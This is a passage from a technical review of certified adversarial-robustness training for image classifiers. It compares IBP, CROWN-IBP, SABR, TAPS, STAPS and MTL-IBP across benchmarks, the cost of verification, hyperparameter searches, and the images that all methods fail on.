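Fan and Li had earlier trained a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 with the same loss as MTL-IBP at α = 0.5, but in stages, as COLT does. IBP certified 26.22% of the images for their network and 34.61% for the one that De Palma and colleagues trained all at once. De Palma and colleagues also used the improved initialisation and regularisation described in the earlier section on schedules. The same loss can therefore lead to very different networks, and a better objective helps only if gradient descent can optimise it well.

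Müller and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of the training loss and the ordinary loss. It is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR. SABR's smaller conflict between the losses could make the search easier, or it could just mean that its objective requires less robustness.

### The time a certificate takes

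Many certificates for the networks in this section require branch and bound, which takes far longer than IBP. Müller and colleagues needed about 28 hours to verify a SABR network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, or ten seconds per image. For STAPS at 2/255, Mao and colleagues needed 4.6 days, eight times as long as training. Many images take almost no time, while others take far longer than the average and run until the time limit. De Palma allows ten minutes per image, and Mao and colleagues allow MN-BaB about seventeen.

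The computation required for verification also limits which networks researchers can evaluate. On ImageNet64, De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound only on networks with α of at least 0.05, although they suspected that smaller values would give a better balance. Mao and colleagues chose their settings using a measure that takes less computation, the share of images on which the classifier withstands all of TAPS's attacks. This share had a correlation with certified accuracy of 0.997 across their CIFAR-10 networks and 0.91 on MNIST.

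Even ten seconds may be too long for a system that needs a proof for each new input while it runs. Mao and colleagues try IBP first, then CROWN-IBP, and use MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier, only where both fail. At 2/255, IBP alone certifies 24.36% of the test images for their best TAPS network and 53.54% for the network trained with IBP. The older method, IBP training, can therefore still be the better choice when there is no time for branch and bound.

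## Benchmarks and hyperparameter searches

The accuracies reported in papers on certified training are hard to compare, because researchers often copy older methods' results from earlier publications instead of running those methods again. The older networks may have had shorter training, weaker verifiers and less tuning. Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods under common conditions for a 2025 benchmark, and Kaulen and colleagues did so in a 2026 automated search over training settings.

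### Six methods under the same conditions

Mao and colleagues trained the standard seven-layer network with six certified training methods. They used the same code, initialisation and schedule throughout, and tuned each method over a grid of settings. The verifier, MN-BaB, ran for up to 1,000 seconds per image. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with natural accuracy in brackets.

| Training | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
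|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | – (99.50) | – (99.50) | – (91.27) | – (91.27) | – (47.96) |
| adversarial (PGD) | ≈0 (99.47) | ≈0 (99.43) | ≈0 (88.67) | ≈0 (78.71) | ≈0 (46.78) |
| IBP | 98.26 (98.87) | 93.80 (98.54) | 55.99 (67.49) | 35.28 (48.51) | 19.82 (26.77) |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.21 (98.94) | 93.90 (98.48) | 57.11 (67.60) | 32.59 (48.25) | 22.14 (28.44) |
| SABR | 98.40 (99.08) | 93.68 (98.66) | 63.61 (77.86) | 35.34 (52.71) | 20.96 (30.58) |
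| TAPS | 98.52 (99.16) | 93.95 (98.56) | 61.27 (74.44) | 35.25 (49.96) | 21.58 (28.64) |
| STAPS | 98.47 (99.11) | 93.64 (98.74) | 64.21 (77.05) | 35.11 (51.49) | 22.31 (30.63) |
| MTL-IBP | 98.37 (99.18) | 93.90 (98.74) | 64.41 (78.82) | 35.41 (54.28) | 27.73 (35.97) |

Certified training has nearly solved MNIST at radius 0.1, where the best certified accuracy is only one point below the natural accuracy of ordinary training. CIFAR-10 is much harder. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues reached 50.02% certified accuracy at radius 2/255 and 32.04% at 8/255. Seven years later, the best figures in the benchmark were 14.4 points higher at 2/255 but only 3.4 points higher at 8/255.

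Some differences between methods are too small to distinguish from variation between random seeds. Over three seeds at 8/255, the average certified accuracies of all methods except CROWN-IBP lie between 34.89% and 35.32%, with standard deviations from 0.18 to 0.62 points. At 2/255, however, MTL-IBP averages 64.00% and IBP 55.32%, a gap far larger than the variation between seeds.

Careful tuning also reduced the lead of newer methods over IBP on MNIST at 0.3. IBP left 8.15% more images uncertified than the best newer method in the published results, and 2.48% more in the benchmark.

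### Where the images are lost

The entries of about zero for adversarial training rest on very few images, because Mao and colleagues stopped testing each network after ten failures. If certification had timed out on all 10,000 images, testing would have taken 116 days per network. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true share of certifiable images of up to about 26%, at the 95% confidence level. But De Palma certified only 1.2% of 500 images for his adversarially trained teacher at 2/255, so the share is probably very small for Mao's networks too.

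Adversarial accuracy helps to explain these failures. The next table divides the CIFAR-10 test images into four groups, calculated from the benchmark's accuracies.

| Radius and training | Wrong without perturbation | Fooled by an attack | Withstands attacks, no proof | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, adversarial | 11.33 | 16.26 | 72.41 | ≈0 |
| 2/255, IBP | 32.51 | 11.39 | 0.11 | 55.99 |
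| 2/255, MTL-IBP | 21.18 | 11.13 | 3.28 | 64.41 |
| 8/255, adversarial | 21.29 | 42.78 | 35.93 | ≈0 |
| 8/255, IBP | 51.49 | 13.03 | 0.20 | 35.28 |
| 8/255, MTL-IBP | 45.72 | 18.26 | 0.61 | 35.41 |

The fourth column gives the most that a perfect verifier could add to certified accuracy. For IBP this is at most 0.2 points, so better verification would barely help these networks. Most of their failures are misclassified unperturbed images. The values are very large for the adversarially trained networks, but it is unknown how many of the uncertified images on which the attacks failed are robust, since the attacks may have missed adversarial examples.

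Mao and colleagues point out that at 8/255, networks trained with SABR withstand attacks on slightly more images than adversarially trained networks do (36.11% versus 35.93%). But this adversarial baseline is weak. EDAC, a stronger form of adversarial training, reached 42.48% on the same architecture, and adversarially trained networks had already passed 50% in 2019.

A gap between training and test accuracy would point to poor generalisation instead. Mao and colleagues adjusted a penalty on the absolute values of the weights until training and validation performance roughly matched. Every certified method needed some penalty at 2/255, but none did at 8/255, where even a small one lowered IBP's certified accuracy from 35.28% to 34.36%.

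This suggests that the 8/255 networks certify not much more than a third of their training images either. Yet the memorising networks described earlier certify all of them, so poor generalisation is unlikely to be the main obstacle at this radius. (Those networks are much larger than the seven-layer one, so the comparison can't separate a lack of capacity from a failed search.)

### Searching for a whole front

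A single pair of accuracies is a poor measure of a method that can trade between standard and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues therefore searched for each method's Pareto front, the set of best trade-offs between the two. They varied the learning rate, optimiser, ramp-up, training radius, penalties and method-specific settings.

Each trial trains one network and measures its natural accuracy and the share of images that verifiers needing little compute can certify. The first ten trials use random settings. The search then fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to each accuracy. The model predicts the result of an untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. The search next tries the setting with the largest expected gain in hypervolume, which for two accuracies is an area.

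Suppose the search has found two networks with natural and certified accuracies of (82, 62) and (79, 64). Each covers the rectangle between its own point and (0, 0). A third network at (81, 63) adds the small area between 79 and 81 in natural accuracy and between 62 and 63 in certified accuracy, so it belongs on the front even though it is not the best on either measure.

For each method on each benchmark, Kaulen and colleagues ran 100 trials from each of three random seeds and merged the resulting fronts. They then ran the complete verifier α,β-CROWN on the best networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. If a front had more than five networks, they verified only one from each group with nearly identical results.

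The fast verifiers do not always rank networks as the complete verifier does. On the CIFAR-10 Pareto front for IBP at 8/255, the rankings were identical, but for MTL-IBP at 2/255, the rank correlation was only 0.33. In that case, the search may have discarded networks that scored poorly with a fast verifier but that branch and bound could have certified well.

The study also used batches of 512 images to make better use of its hardware, although preliminary runs had shown that large batches hurt certified training. Both choices could make its fronts worse than the best attainable.

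### What retuning gained

The table compares the originally published results with those of the 2026 search. Kaulen and colleagues chose two configurations of each method for comparison with earlier work, and the table shows the higher of the two certified accuracies, with natural accuracy in brackets.

| Data set and radius | Method | First published | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 52.85 (66.84) | 55.99 (69.18) |
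| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 53.97 (71.52) | 60.94 (76.33) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 62.84 (79.24) | 64.44 (80.15) |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 63.24 (80.11) | 64.54 (79.87) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 34.97 (48.94) | 35.35 (50.98) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 33.38 (46.29) | 34.41 (52.47) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 35.13 (52.38) | 34.96 (54.93) |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.44 (53.35) | 35.27 (54.18) |
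| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 17.87 (25.92) | 21.60 (32.12) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 17.93 (25.62) | 22.20 (30.82) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 20.46 (28.85) | 28.86 (40.61) |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 26.09 (37.56) | 30.67 (39.75) |

Poor tuning explains more of the old gap for some methods and data sets than for others. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP's gap to MTL-IBP in certified accuracy shrank from 9.3 to 3.6 points, while IBP's shrank only from 10.4 to 8.6. On TinyImageNet, IBP fell slightly further behind because the newer method gained more from tuning. The paper's conclusion that earlier advances were less pronounced than assumed therefore fits CIFAR-10 better than TinyImageNet.

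The gains don't seem to come from differences in code. When Kaulen and colleagues trained with previously published settings in their own code, they got results similar to the original ones wherever the verifiers were comparable.

But retuning can also change what the network is trained to do. The search could mix the ordinary loss back into IBP and CROWN-IBP. In the CROWN-IBP network with 60.94% certified accuracy, the ordinary loss ends up with about 63% of the weight. (The appendix seems to list the final weight as a fraction of the starting weight, so this figure is the product of the two.) The mixed loss is no longer a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss. It resembles MTL-IBP with an unperturbed image in place of the adversarial one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from a better objective rather than from better tuning of the original one.

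One comparison nearly isolates the effect of the search. At 8/255, the 2018 network of Gowal and colleagues had 49.49% natural and 32.04% certified accuracy, while a network on the 2026 IBP front has 56.87% and 32.83%. The two networks have the same convolutional and dense layers, apart from batch normalisation, which can be merged into the weights after training. The 2018 network's training ended with equal weights on the ordinary and IBP losses, and by the same calculation the 2026 network's ordinary loss also ends with a weight of almost exactly one half.

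The older architecture therefore had weights that were more than seven points better on natural accuracy than those found in 2018, and no worse on certified accuracy, under essentially the same final loss. Regularisation and other details differed, and these are test accuracies rather than loss values, but the difference is so large that much of it is probably due to the 2018 search.

### The settings that mattered most

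Kaulen and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in predicted accuracy came from each setting. For IBP and CROWN-IBP, the weight on the ordinary loss was among the most important settings, and the best networks were often trained with a higher weight, kept for longer, than in recent work. They conclude that researchers should not have abandoned the gradual shift from the ordinary loss to the certified one.

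For CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy also depended strongly on the weight given to the tighter bound at the end of training. In the search, which did not use earlier results, the best-certified network at 2/255 ended training with full weight on the tighter bound, and the one at 8/255 ended with none. Zhang and colleagues had chosen the same weights by hand in 2019. This is further evidence that tight linear bounds help at small radii and hurt at large ones.

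The most important settings were the size of the small box for SABR and the share of IBP in the loss for MTL-IBP. The training and attack radii also mattered. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the best-certified SABR network used a training radius about 1.5 times the test radius, and the MTL-IBP networks improved with more passes of ordinary training at the start.

The large gains on TinyImageNet came with an IBP weight of only about 0.001 in MTL-IBP, compared with 0.05 in the 2025 benchmark. The attacks also covered a region more than twice the usual radius. Mao and colleagues could not have found this setting, because the smallest weight in their grid was 0.01. The 2026 search did not go below 0.001, so smaller weights might do better.

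The choice of optimiser may also have mattered. Earlier work on these methods relied on Adam, but 28 of the 35 configurations in the appendix use one of its variants, RAdam or AdamW. Many of the configurations come from the same runs, so this is weak evidence that the variants are better.

### The stall at large radii

The search raised natural accuracy at 8/255 but hardly changed the highest certified accuracy. The best in the appendix is 35.74%, from an MTL-IBP network, only 3.7 points above the 2018 result. IBP and CROWN-IBP produced the networks with the highest natural accuracies on the combined front, and SABR and MTL-IBP produced those with the highest certified accuracies. The results of all four methods are close along the whole front.

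Results on MNIST at 0.3 look similar. IBP reached 94.00% certified accuracy, slightly more than MTL-IBP's 93.73% and SABR's 93.55%, even though the verifier had only 300 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues believe IBP-based training has probably reached a performance barrier on this benchmark.

The search space for SABR was too narrow at these radii. Kaulen and colleagues limited the small box to half the training radius, but earlier work had used 0.7 times the radius at 8/255. This contradicts their statement that the search space covers all values from earlier work. The best-certified SABR network reported for 8/255 is at the upper limit. The narrow range probably doesn't explain the stall, since Mao and colleagues used 0.7 and obtained 35.34%.

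The four losses may agree because 35% is near the limit for this network, or because all four searches fail in a similar way. The methods share an architecture, an initialisation and a reliance on IBP, so their agreement is weaker evidence for a limit than it appears. Any such limit does not apply to all networks, since SortNet, which uses distance-like neurons, certifies about 40% at the same radius.

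### Tuning on the test images

Researchers in this field usually tune hyperparameters on test accuracy, which inflates the results because some settings score well by luck on the test images or with a particular seed.

The 2025 benchmark suggests how much results depend on the seed. Mao and colleagues tuned with one fixed seed and later reported averages over three. On CIFAR-10, the main results for certified accuracy exceed these averages in nine of twelve cases, by about 0.2 points on average. Kaulen and colleagues also acknowledge that results depend on the seed. When they used three seeds to retrain the networks on their 2/255 fronts, some networks were worse than others on both measures. They treat only differences above half a point as significant.

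When they tuned hyperparameters on a held-out fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images instead of on the test images, the resulting fronts were worse throughout at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overstated how well these methods generalise.

This effect is in the expected direction, but its size is uncertain. The paper does not make clear whether the final networks trained on only the remaining 40,000 images. If they did, they would do somewhat worse for that reason alone. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which doubling the training set added about five points of certified accuracy to Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. At that rate, removing a fifth of the images would lower certified accuracy by about 1.6 points. The figure may not apply to IBP training, but retraining the chosen networks on all 50,000 images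 would show how large the effect is.

A fair search also takes a lot of computation. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the trials took 237 hours and the final verification took 1,315 hours. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced verification to 208 hours and left the front almost unchanged.

### Newer methods against retuned old ones

Tuning can help as much as a new method. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, De Palma reached 81.59% natural and 64.43% certified accuracy by distilling from an adversarially trained teacher. One retuned SABR network reached 81.96% and 64.11% without a teacher. On TinyImageNet, distillation gave 43.86% natural and 27.61% certified accuracy, while retuned SABR gave 42.10% and 27.42%.

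These comparisons slightly favour SABR, because its figures come from the best of 300 trials, while De Palma's are averages over six runs. Still, they make it hard to say how much distillation would add to a fully tuned method. The search did not include distillation, or the adversarial distillation that Melis and colleagues proposed in June 2026.

### Inside the trained networks

Mao and colleagues also estimated how many neurons in each network were unstable by sampling 50 points in the box around an image and counting the neurons that were active at some points and inactive at others. This can only underestimate the true number, since it might miss neurons that switch only at other points. IBP's bounds give an overestimate. The table shows both estimates as percentages of all neurons, for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, along with the share of test images that each verifier certifies.

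| Training | Unstable, sampled | Unstable, IBP bounds | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.97 | 1.26 | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.16 | 1.69 | 49.92 | 54.86 | 57.11 |
| TAPS | 1.00 | 1.68 | 28.22 | 50.14 | 61.27 |
| SABR | 1.37 | 2.82 | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 |
| STAPS | 1.32 | 2.64 | 0.72 | 30.92 | 64.21 |
| MTL-IBP | 1.53 | 3.42 | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 |

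The seven-layer network has about 230,000 ReLUs, so it has 3,500 to 7,900 unstable neurons per image when trained with MTL-IBP and 2,200 to 2,900 when trained with IBP. Branch and bound rarely has to check every combination of active and inactive neurons, which would be infeasible even for 2,200 of them, because the bounds usually become positive after far fewer splits. The network with the highest certified accuracy has the most unstable neurons and needs the strongest verifier for nearly two thirds of its certificates.

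On MNIST, both adversarial and certified training left far fewer unstable neurons than ordinary training. At a radius of 0.1, IBP left about a third as many as EDAC. This helps explain why verifiers succeed on one kind of network and fail on the other, although the looseness of the bounds also matters.

Propagation tightness, which measures how little IBP overestimates, is related to accuracy in a similar way. At the smaller radii on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the accuracy certified by a complete verifier fell steadily as tightness rose, and the best networks had a tightness close to 0. At the larger radii, tightness was much higher for every method, and networks with similar tightness could have quite different certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues conclude that weaker regularisation helps at small radii but can hurt at large ones.

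They also measured how many neurons are active on unperturbed images. In ordinary networks, 42.99% are active on MNIST and 35.79% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.1, networks trained with TAPS and MTL-IBP had fewer active neurons than those trained with IBP but were more accurate. At 0.3, they had more active neurons than IBP networks. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, adversarial training kept many neurons active, but no certified training method did.

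A shortage of active neurons could therefore contribute to the stall at 8/255. One would expect this failure from a search that switches neurons off early and can't easily reactivate them. But inactive neurons also make bounds tighter, so a perfect optimiser might switch off many of them too. To separate these explanations, one could restart training from a network with more active neurons and check whether it reaches a lower loss.

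### Images that every method fails on

The six certified methods tend to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of the 10,000 test images were certified for none of the six networks and how many for all six. They compared these counts with the counts expected if the networks failed independently.

| Data set and radius | None, observed | None, expected | All six, observed | All six, expected |
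|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 93 | 0 | 9,743 | 9,062 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 452 | 0 | 9,180 | 6,816 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 2,350 | 35 | 4,311 | 507 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5,206 | 766 | 2,268 | 18 |

The choice of verifier does not explain this. MN-BaB and OVAL, another branch-and-bound verifier, disagreed on only 15 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and nine at 8/255. Using a smaller network doesn't change the pattern much either. On MNIST at 0.3, 620 images were uncertified for the seven-layer IBP network, and 526 of them were also uncertified for a five-layer one.

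Mao and colleagues suggest that each image may have an intrinsic difficulty, and that training could improve by starting with the easy ones. But the counts would look the same if the images were hard only for this kind of training, since all six networks have the same architecture and kind of initialisation, and were trained on the same images with IBP in the loss.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the six networks together certify 4,794 images (48%), counting every image that at least one of them certifies, while no single network certifies much more than 35%. This gap doesn't prove that much better weights exist, because each network may certify some images only by failing on others. For example, ten networks that each give the same answer for every image, one for each class, would together certify every image, though each would be useless.

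Adversarially trained networks offer a better test. Brau and colleagues report that the best of them, trained on 300 million generated images, withstands attacks on 74% of the CIFAR-10 test images at the same radius, 8/255. It therefore fails on about 2,600 images. Even if all of these were among the 5,206 that none of the certified networks could handle, about 2,600 others would remain. The adversarially trained network thus correctly classifies at least half of the shared failures under every attack tried so far.

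Unless the attacks missed many adversarial examples, the difficulty comes from something the six certified networks share rather than from the images themselves. It could be the networks' size, their training data or their reliance on IBP. More data alone is unlikely to solve the problem, because the networks seem to be certifiably robust on so few of their own training images.

On MNIST, it is still unclear whether intrinsic difficulty explains why no certified method handles 452 of the images at radius 0.3. EDAC's network withstands attacks on 95.02% of the images at that radius and fails on the other 498, which is close to 452. If the two sets are mostly the same images, intrinsic difficulty would be a plausible explanation.
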